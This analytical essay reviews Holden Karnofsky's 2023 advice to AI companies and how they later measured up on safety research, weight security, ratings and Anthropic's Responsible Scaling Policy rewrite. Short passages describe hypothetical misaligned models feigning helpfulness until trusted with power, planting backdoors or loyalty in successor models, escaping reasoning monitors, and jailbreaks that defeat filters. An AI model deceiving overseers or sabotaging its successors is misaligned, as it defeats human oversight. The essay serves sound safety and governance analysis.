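# Holden Karnofsky's 2023 advice to AI companies and how the companies measured up

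## What Karnofsky asked for and how readers answered

On 20 February 2023 Holden Karnofsky published *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* on his personal blog, Cold Takes. The post lists advice for major AI companies, by which he meant firms that advance the state of the art or could play a large part in how people end up using very powerful AI. Much of the advice concerns what a company should do when safety and profit conflict. The post does not name any company as a good or bad example and sets no targets or dates, so anyone who compares the advice with what the companies did later has to choose their own criteria.

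Karnofsky came to the subject from philanthropy. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save lives most cheaply. He then co-founded Open Philanthropy, where he oversaw billions of dollars in grants, as Wiblin and Harris recount in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), a podcast transcript with notes. According to the Carnegie Endowment's biographical page, *Holden Karnofsky*, Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk work since 2015. It also made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the interviewer asked him whether he regretted that grant.

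Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive when the post appeared, but he soon left that role. Three days after the post, he announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023) that he would explore working directly on AI safety, beginning with safety standards. He stayed at Open Philanthropy as Director of AI Strategy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, where he led a rewrite of its safety policy.

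### The picture behind the advice

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky had in mind systems that could do essentially everything people do to advance science and technology. In an earlier essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. By February 2023 he thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of it within ten years.

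The speed of what would follow alarmed him. Whoever has one such system can run many copies of it, use the copies to improve AI, and then run more. He told Wiblin and Harris that the whole case for concern holds even if no AI ever becomes smarter than the most capable humans, because the copies could outnumber us. If events move that fast, society cannot count on adapting to problems as they appear. Any safeguard that takes years to build has to be started early, which is why the post's title includes the word "today".

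Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI first among the risks, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, possibly against human interests. Developers train AI systems largely by trial and error. In his guide to the AI posts on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that this training could produce systems that deceive and manipulate people, and that developers could find it very hard to tell whether a system has dangerous aims.

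He compared the situation to a race through a minefield. Some developers are cautious and take misalignment seriously, while others mainly want to deploy AI for their own gain. A cautious developer who runs too fast may cause the disaster itself, and one who stops leaves the incautious with the most powerful systems. Karnofsky thought four things would help:

- alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims they are meant to have;
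- strong security, so that nobody can steal a powerful model;
- "standards and monitoring", his term for agreed tests of when an AI system is dangerous, with checks that developers act on them;
- successful, careful AI projects, meaning developers that stay at the front of the field and put their position to work on reducing risk.

The last of these is in tension with the rest, since it calls for somebody to build the dangerous technology. *How to make the best of the most important century?* explains why Karnofsky did not drop it. In what he called the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building transformative AI too quickly or recklessly, so the useful actions are those that slow things down and build trust between rivals. In the "competition" frame, the outcome depends on who gets there first, so a person who trusts a particular country or company should help it move faster.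 The two frames often recommend opposite actions. Karnofsky put serious weight on both, but he feared that people would overrate competition. He wrote that beating the bad guys is more stirring than avoiding an impersonal accident, that people are overconfident about who the good guys are, and that speeding up a favored company tends to be lucrative.

The weight each frame deserves depends heavily on how hard alignment is, and experts disagreed widely about that. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5 percent to above 95 percent, with answers spread throughout that range.

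### The list

In the post's own order, Karnofsky asked companies to do the following.

1. Give alignment research, safety standards and security more than the market would reward. This includes hiring for safety teams and giving them real power, working with outside researchers, drafting tests for dangerous abilities, and trying out exotic security arrangements before anyone needs them.
2. Avoid unnecessary hype and acceleration, where acceleration means anything that brings more powerful AI sooner than it would otherwise have come. As a default, the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers the better.
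3. Prepare for decisions that will cost money. A company can choose a legal structure that frees its leaders to put humanity ahead of shareholders, discuss in advance when it would stop training stronger models, and practice on smaller questions, such as whether to publish a result. It can pick employees and investors who would accept a loss, and it can state how it would act in a crisis, though Karnofsky thought such commitments should generally be non-binding.
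4. Succeed. A company that cannot raise money, recruit and build cutting-edge systems has little influence to use well.

Karnofsky wrote least about the fourth because he thought companies would attend to it anyway and he had no special insight into how to do it. He called the balance between success and caution a tightrope and gave no rule for striking that balance.

The post ends with three measures that Karnofsky was less excited about, though some companies present them as benefits to society. The first is restricting models so that users cannot make pornography or misleading text and images. He supported versions of this, but thought the hype from demonstrating a model's abilities might be more dangerous than the direct harm. The second is open-sourcing models, and he later softened the wording of that passage. The third is urging governments to pay more attention to AI.

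### A test for good intentions

Companies describe many of their decisions as good for humanity. Karnofsky habitually asked whether the wish to commercialize successfully would justify the same decision by itself. For example, customers dislike abusive chatbots, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would train its chatbot not to be toxic. Such training therefore tells an outsider almost nothing about how a company would behave if safety cost it sales. It also may not address the risk Karnofsky cared about, because a model that is polite in ordinary use could still have aims nobody intended. He expected companies to apply illusory fixes of roughly this kind.

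The test considers only why a company took a measure, not how much the measure helps. Protection against ordinary hackers makes commercial sense, for example, but it also protects the model. Applied strictly, the test would also discount nearly everything, because a firm can always hope that restraint will win it admirers. Karnofsky partly conceded this in a footnote. He wrote that companies might take safety measures for the sake of publicity, recruiting or staff morale, and he counted that as good news because it would mean that enough people care about AI risk to make caution good for business. A decision with a commercial explanation may therefore be what one should hope to see. The test probably works best for expensive measures that few people will notice, such as security measures that customers never see.

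### Unnamed companies and a disclosed interest

Karnofsky maintained that his suggestions were realistic. He wrote that for each one, he could name more than one AI company that had made a serious effort at it, beyond what pure profit-seeking would have called for. He declined to name any because he did not want an argument about whom he had and had not linked to, and he invited readers to give examples in the comments. Readers therefore cannot check the claim, or tell whether he had the same few companies in mind for every suggestion.

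Karnofsky disclosed in the post's first footnote that his wife worked at Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI, and owned equity in both. He did not mention her position, which came out a month later in the comments on his leave of absence. A reader named Ofer had cited the footnote there and asked how he would handle conflicts of interest. Ofer warned that AI companies could easily end up with self-regulation designed mostly to look helpful and keep governments away, and that conflicts of interest usually work through bias and self-deception rather than conscious calculation.

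Karnofsky replied that his wife was Anthropic's president and co-founder. She had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80 percent of her Anthropic equity to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He said he regularly disclosed the conflict of interest at the start of meetings, and that he might limit himself to advice without formal powers or decide he could not work on standards at all. Adam Scholl raised the issue again in 2024, under *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky's announcement that he was moving to that think tank. Scholl suggested that Karnofsky might be among the people who stood to lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky answered that his wife was not then planning to sell her whole stake.

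None of this makes the advice wrong, and much of it would cost Anthropic money. Karnofsky's interest matters most where the advice suits a company like Anthropic, as when he says that careful developers should stay at the front, that standards should begin as self-regulation, and that companies should not seek government attention. He gave reasons for all of these, which readers can judge without relying much on his word, but his claim about unnamed companies rests on his word alone. He was well placed to know, having also sat on OpenAI's board, but he had a conflict of interest.

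### A small readership

Few people responded in writing. Karnofsky posted copies on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), two discussion sites used by many people concerned about AI risk. The LessWrong copy reached a score of 38 and drew three comments, one of them Karnofsky's own. Sam Ward agreed with almost all of the analysis but disputed the advice on governments, and Karnofsky replied. Another reader thought government work was very important but also intractable. Nobody took up the invitation to name companies. The EA Forum copy drew eight comments, most of them in a single thread about shutting down AI research. The announcement of his leave of absence, posted on the EA Forum that same week, scored 420.

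In a comment on an earlier post in the series, a reader worried that every AI company would present itself as the careful one and so excuse its race for more capable models, and that none would know when to pause. Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern and linked to the new post, saying its measures could make a pause more likely.

The post found some use as a reference. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Ideas for AI labs*, a reading list for AI strategy researchers, placed it in the opening group of general lists, although he gave his highest praise to a survey of expert opinion containing 100 ideas. TYPE III AUDIO included it in its recordings of readings from the AI Safety Fundamentals governance course. Later lists tried to be more specific and partly succeeded, but AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* admits that some of its items still came down to "do good things in area X".

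### Should the companies shut down instead?

The most serious challenge came from Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, in the EA Forum thread. Miller thought Karnofsky had left out the most helpful step, which was for the companies to stop doing AI research, perhaps for a few centuries. He wrote that almost everyone in the discussion agreed that the risk was potentially catastrophic and alignment far from solved, and he asked why anyone should encourage the companies at all. He doubted that regulation or gentle persuasion could stop them, given arms races and corporate incentives, but thought moral stigma might. Stigma had handicapped or ended other fields of research, he argued, and social media would now spread it faster. If investing in AI or working on it became shameful, he expected the field to lose money and talent.

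Another reader objected that AI was attracting heavy investment and that ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months. Miller replied that moral disgust can be stronger than greed. He developed the idea in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), which he entered in an Open Philanthropy essay contest.

Karnofsky replied briefly that a way to slow or stop AI development reliably and worldwide would be worth considering, but he did not think telling particular companies to close was a promising step toward it. He said partial progress could even be worse than none if it slowed only the relatively cautious companies.

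This seems right as a reply to the call for companies to close. If the most careful of several leading developers closes, its staff and customers can go to the others, and AI development continues with less caution among the leaders. The reply is weaker against stigma, because Miller wanted to shame the whole field, and a taboo that reached investors and recruits everywhere would slow the reckless companies too. But shame works best on people already disposed to feel it, and those people are likely to be concentrated in the more cautious companies.

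Uneven slowing also gains less time than one might expect. Karnofsky later quoted a comment on this by the researcher Carl Shulman, which was about regulation but applies equally to stigma. The movements against nuclear power and genetically modified crops cut adoption of those technologies by more than half, which was enough to matter for decades. In AI, Shulman noted, the effective computing power behind the leading systems grows fourfold or more each year. At that rate, a holdout with one sixteenth of the leaders' resources reaches their present level in two years at most (4 × 4 = 16). A campaign that suppressed fifteen sixteenths of the industry would therefore gain about two years, far short of Miller's centuries. Shulman thought even extra months could be valuable if alignment researchers used them well.

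Karnofsky's reply, however, creates a problem for his own list. He too was relying on social pressure, since he hoped that new companies would adopt safety standards partly because refusing would put off employees and investors. Any burdensome precaution also slows the company that takes it, so his warning about slowing only the cautious applies in a milder form to much of what he recommended. His position needs some companies to be more cautious than others and to stay that way under competition. Whether any will is an empirical question, and he had declined to say which companies he expected to do so. He acknowledged the downside, telling Wiblin and Harris that an AI company that chases profit and speed gives everyone less time to work out what is going on and takes the place of someone who might have used the same money and expertise better.

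In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, rejected the common view that AI companies all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, one company's exit would not lead the others to slow down, which supports his answer to Miller. It would also mean that companies that don't want to slow down are unlikely to do so on advice, and would do so only under outside pressure, whether from law or of the kind Miller had in mind.

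## Alignment research and protection against theft

When Karnofsky wrote, nobody knew whether some companies would stay more cautious than their rivals. Outsiders can look for evidence in the companies' alignment research, much of which is published. Security is harder for them to judge because companies publish very little about it.

### Research that customers do not pay for

In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky asked for more than larger safety teams. He wanted companies to encourage their best flexible researchers to work on safety, and to do good research on the crucial problems. He included research on misuse and threat assessment as well as alignment. He expected partnerships with outside safety researchers to be difficult, but thought companies that cared enough would find ways to form them.

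Alignment researchers ask whether a model that behaves well has aims nobody intended, and how anyone would find out. Companies would train a chatbot to be polite anyway, but that is a different job, and few customers are paying for alignment research.

Karnofsky was a little optimistic in assuming that commercial pressure would ensure ordinary good behavior. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies using grades from a panel of outside experts. The panel gave Elon Musk's company xAI a failing grade on current harms and criticized it over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors on a large scale.

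The index also includes a count of safety publications. Stein-Perlman collected them up to July 2025 for AI Lab Watch, and the institute's staff extended the collection through May 2026. It covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse, and leaves out research on making models more capable.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
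| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A count gives major and minor results the same weight and doesn't adjust for the size of the company, so the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind means little. The gap between the top three and xAI is harder to explain this way. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company did not answer the institute's survey this time, so the institute could have missed a team that publishes nothing, but outsiders can't build on unpublished research.

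Few figures on safety staff are available. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research, and asked them to separate immediate product safety from longer-term work, a distinction close to Karnofsky's own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named teams but gave no headcount. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, reporting ten or more people on a team that blocks misuse and filters outputs, which is product safety.

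OpenAI made the most specific promise of resources. In July 2023 it pledged to give a new "Superalignment" team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month that the company had never delivered the promised computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, 20 percent of its mid-2023 computing power would have become a small share of its total as the company grew. None of the index's 37 indicators covers computing power spent on safety, so outsiders have no good way to compare companies on it.

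Karnofsky recognized in the post that a safety team also needs power. The index's reviewers objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises them on dangerous models. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Barrett reported in *AI safety shake-up* (2026) that safety researchers publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. Resignations are ambiguous evidence, though, because a company without safety researchers would have no such resignations.

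In at least one documented case, a company's stated goals led its researchers to take up safety work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky explained the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk. He wrote that researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop users from tricking a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons, largely because the policy created pressure to do so. He conceded that this was not obviously the best use of their time. One commenter thought that about ten hours of effort would still defeat the safeguards on basically any model, a trivial delay for someone serious about building a weapon, but admitted to having spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

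The leading companies support outside researchers on a modest scale. Anthropic's Fellows Program funds and mentors people for four months at a time. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which funds independent research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, created the project. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable program at Meta or xAI.

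Outside researchers find it harder to get access to the models than to get money. Anthropic and OpenAI typically give them up to about $1,000 of credit to use the standard models, and reserve deeper access for selected testers. The credit lets researchers study how a model responds, but not examine its internal workings. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral offer better access because they publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This gives everyone else the same access, including people with no interest in safety.

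### How far the research has come

In his July 2025 interview with Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said alignment research had become much more practical. Researchers can now deliberately train a model to have bad aims, then test ways of detecting or removing them. Because they know which aims they planted, they can tell whether a method worked.

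A model that developed such aims by itself would be harder to catch. Karnofsky thought its best strategy might be to act helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of a great deal. Researchers might find hints of deception inside the model, but he doubted they would have convincing evidence if it never misbehaved.

Companies now monitor models' reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it uses one of its strongest models to review its internal coding agents, including everything they write while reasoning, and to flag actions that users did not intend. Google DeepMind's safety framework lists similar monitoring as a safeguard the company could add when it uses models internally for high-risk work. This monitoring would be much less useful if models stopped showing their reasoning.

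Researchers have lowered their expectations of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set 2027 as the target for tools that reliably detect most model problems. That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and look instead for partial understanding that is useful in practice.

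A company that detects a dangerous aim in a model can decline to use it, so one of the index's reviewers was too quick to reject interpretability as a main safety strategy on the grounds that "detection is not prevention." But good research helps only if the company is willing to act on the results. The panel gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety, the category that includes alignment research. The institute found no explicit strategy at any of the nine companies for keeping very advanced AI under control.

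### What a thief gets

A careful company may spend months testing a model, restrict who can use it and watch for misuse. But its filters and monitors run on its own computers, so someone who steals the weights can run the model without them, and can also retrain it to help with harmful requests. The cautious company would then have paid to build a dangerous system for someone who will use it recklessly. This would defeat Karnofsky's hope that cautious developers could stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safer.

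According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The institute lists Mythos among the systems that companies thought too consequential to release without strong restrictions, but anyone who stole the weights could run the model without those restrictions.

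The research organization RAND describes five levels of security for model weights, according to the attackers each should stop:

- level 1 should stop amateurs;
- level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets;
- level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders;
- level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states' hackers;
- level 5 should stop those states even when the theft is a top priority for them.

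Karnofsky noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that RAND considered level 5 impossible at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. He thought a company that defended itself this heavily could not also develop AI quickly.

### Anthropic's push for ASL-3 security

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, call for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 protections because it could not convincingly show that its models were safe enough without them. ASL-3 includes a security standard and deployment rules.

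Karnofsky called the standard's effect on security a mixed success. It led Anthropic to build up its security staff and systems more aggressively, which he thought was good. But it also directed much of that effort to a few measures for protecting weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Weights are very large files, so these limits make copying them slow and easier to notice.

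People at Anthropic disagreed about what they were trying to achieve. Some believed that even a technically skilled employee with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky thought was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, and he believed Anthropic probably met that lower bar even without the data limits. If he was right on both points, the much-discussed limits were insufficient to stop skilled insiders and unnecessary for meeting the lower bar. He still thought they were a reasonable bet, and they may slow some thieves even if they do not settle whether Anthropic met the standard.

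The next levels were harder to meet. People generally took the old RSP to mean that Anthropic would need to protect its weights from state-backed hackers once its models reached certain abilities. The company's leaders thought this could well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

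Anthropic employees had told the commenter who was skeptical of the classifiers that the company was aiming for protection against states and would pause if it fell short. The commenter replied that the goal was unachievable and predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. Since the 2026 rewrite, RAND's level 4 has been a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer has to reach it alone.

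### Second thoughts about theft

By then, Karnofsky had come to doubt that weight theft deserved so much emphasis, and he took responsibility for having stressed it. He still thought it was extremely important, but he worried that Anthropic had neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks.

He had given a further reason in the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. If ten companies have similarly capable models and three of them somehow make theft impossible, a state that wants such a model will steal it from one of the other seven. The world therefore gains little safety until all ten have protected themselves.

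Sabotage is different because each company that protects itself gives the world another model it can rely on. An attacker might plant a backdoor (a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when triggered) or a secret loyalty to someone other than the model's owner. If attackers corrupt seven of the ten models, the other three are still reliable. A company that can prove its model has not been tampered with also has a selling point. Karnofsky therefore suggested putting less weight on confidentiality (keeping secrets from attackers) and more on integrity (keeping a model working as its owner intends).

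Integrity matters more as AI does more AI research, because a misaligned model that helps build its successor could make the successor loyal to it. Anthropic has promised to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or models. This is the kind of security Karnofsky recommended, although the AI reviewing the logs could also be unreliable.

The argument against stressing theft depends on the ten models being about equally good. When one company is well ahead, a thief cannot get an equally good model elsewhere, so that company's protection helps even if no other company has any. Future of Life Institute described Mythos as the strongest model of the time, so by mid-2026 Anthropic may have been the company whose weights most needed protecting. The value of that protection depends on how long the lead lasts. Published weights also limit it,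 because anyone can download those models without stealing them.

The revised view is also convenient for Anthropic, because it makes a requirement the company did not expect to meet less important. But readers can check the ten-company argument for themselves, and it explains why one company's spending on secrecy may do less good than Karnofsky first thought.

### Grades from outside

Several groups score AI companies on safety. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates their published safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch tracked their practices more broadly until its last update in September 2025. The institute's index is the broadest. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert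 graded only the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

Future of Life Institute published these grades in July 2026:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
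| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Since the previous edition, in December 2025, OpenAI's grade had fallen from a C+ and xAI's from a D, while Meta's had risen from a D.

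The broad ranking is probably more reliable than the small differences. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. It also campaigns on the issue. When the index was released, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff," according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute left the grading to others, but it chose the indicators and gathered the evidence.

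The overall grade is a poor measure of how well a company followed Karnofsky's advice. The index covers published alignment research, support for outside researchers, safety frameworks and legal structure, all of which he asked for, but it also gives credit for watermarking, privacy and support for regulation, which were not part of his advice. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company following his advice to stay among the leading developers could hardly sign that. No indicator covers hype, acceleration or whether investors would accept a loss.

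The index also doesn't grade what companies spend to protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A company that spent heavily on security its customers never see would do well on Karnofsky's test for good intentions but get no credit for that spending in the index.

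## Safety standards, advance commitments and company structure

The index does grade companies' published safety frameworks, which grew partly out of Karnofsky's work. He had suggested on Cold Takes that companies draft standards with blanks to fill in: "An AI system is dangerous if we observe that it's able to ___," followed by the measures the company would take. A leading company could promise not to build or deploy any system it could not convincingly show to be safe. Newer companies would feel some pressure to promise the same, and governments could eventually write similar principles into regulations and treaties.

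Karnofsky advised companies to keep their commitments generally non-binding, because nobody can predict the future well enough to write good binding ones. This is in tension with his reason for valuing commitments, which was that they would hinder people at the company who wanted to deploy something unsafe. A commitment that is easy to revise won't hinder them much.

### How the blanks became policy

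In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). An RSP consists of if-then commitments, which require specific safeguards if a model has a specific dangerous ability. He recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* hoping that companies would hurry to build safeguards they had publicly called necessary, since falling short would be embarrassing. Regulators could then require what companies already did. He wrote that a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

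METR's proposal included an escape clause that let a cautious company continue if its rivals' systems posed unacceptable risks and the company had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how the policy's escape clause changed. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of its capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still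 opened by calling the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic, and write that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic (2026) noted when explaining its 2026 rewrite that governments had started to require developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk.

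Companies must now publish a safety standard, but they still decide most of what it contains. This is close to the path Karnofsky sketched in 2023, but it doesn't go as far. He wrote in 2026 that lawmakers had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under given conditions.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of the RSP, a change Karnofsky had been advocating for about a year. Anthropic dropped the implied pledge to pause if it could not keep risk acceptably low. It now lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately what it thinks every leading developer should do.

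Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The company also took on new duties to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The report must assess the overall danger from the company's models, including some it uses only internally, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The roadmap lists public goals that are not hard commitments, and the company grades its own progress on them.

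Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. In either case it still promises to delay development if necessary, but only for models above a very high capability threshold and with clear or strong evidence about its rivals' work. Since companies keep much of that work secret, Anthropic may seldom have enough evidence for the promise to apply.

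### What happened to one threshold

The old policy set a threshold at AI that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model with bad aims and explaining how it had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would have liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, AI that could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

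Anthropic has since revised the wording. Under version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, the threshold is crossed if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one year. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two such years in one would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed of progress.

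| | Before the rewrite | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Automating an entry-level researcher's work | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or doubling the speed of AI progress |
| Anthropic's own plan | An affirmative case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models | Security research, monitoring of AI development, alignment assessments, and Risk Reports with outside review |
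| Recommendation to the industry | None | A strong argument that users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic therefore plans to do more than before, but later, and it no longer unconditionally promises to make a convincing argument for safety.

Under version 3.4, the threshold also isn't crossed if progress stays constant or slows, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. If growth in computing power slowed and AI models made up the difference, they could be doing most of the research, with many chances to tamper with their successors, without crossing the threshold. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models in a position to commit serious sabotage. For these models, it promises to report on their abilities, behavior and monitoring, and it expects to meet its own recommended standard but does not guarantee it.

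### Karnofsky's case for flexibility

The original plan depended on Anthropic recognizing when a model had become dangerous. It would then add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high.

Biological weapons are the main example. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company cannot use those tests to argue that risk is low. But a model that passes may still not help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky expects a company that paused on this kind of evidence to look alarmist and to help its rivals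 recruit and raise money.

He also thought the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

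Anthropic could have dealt with this problem by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, rather than by removing the consequences. Karnofsky was wary of committing to outside review too soon because suitable reviewers are scarce. Many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety organizations and could become major donors to them. For now, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public report.

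Karnofsky's best example of a commitment succeeding is Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. People across the company had to make the filters work in its products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and persuade partner companies to use them. He thinks busy people with other priorities did this because of the RSP. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards, employees considering a change would point out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

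He concluded that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as a runner may do better chasing a personal record than a world record. The Roadmap follows this approach, and its early results are encouraging. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, although it had been only moderately confident of succeeding. But Anthropic sets the goals and judges whether it has met them, so an early finish could mean that a goal was too easy.

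### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many people had understood the RSP as a promise. The reader who had doubted Anthropic's filters wrote in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that on more than a dozen occasions employees had described the policy as binding, and that they had contrasted it with any vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward. The commenter cited a discussion with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the RSP as clear about when the company would pause.

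Hubinger replied that he had been defending the clarity of the text and had not said that Anthropic would never change it. The commenter answered that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what.

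The commenter who cited Hubinger thought Karnofsky himself had been clear and consistent. Another reader disagreed, citing a 2024 report in which Karnofsky described if-then commitments as including delays to AI development "if needed". Karnofsky replied that he had always expected these policies to work mainly through regulation. He said he had also generally discussed escape clauses, and the 2024 report does contain one.

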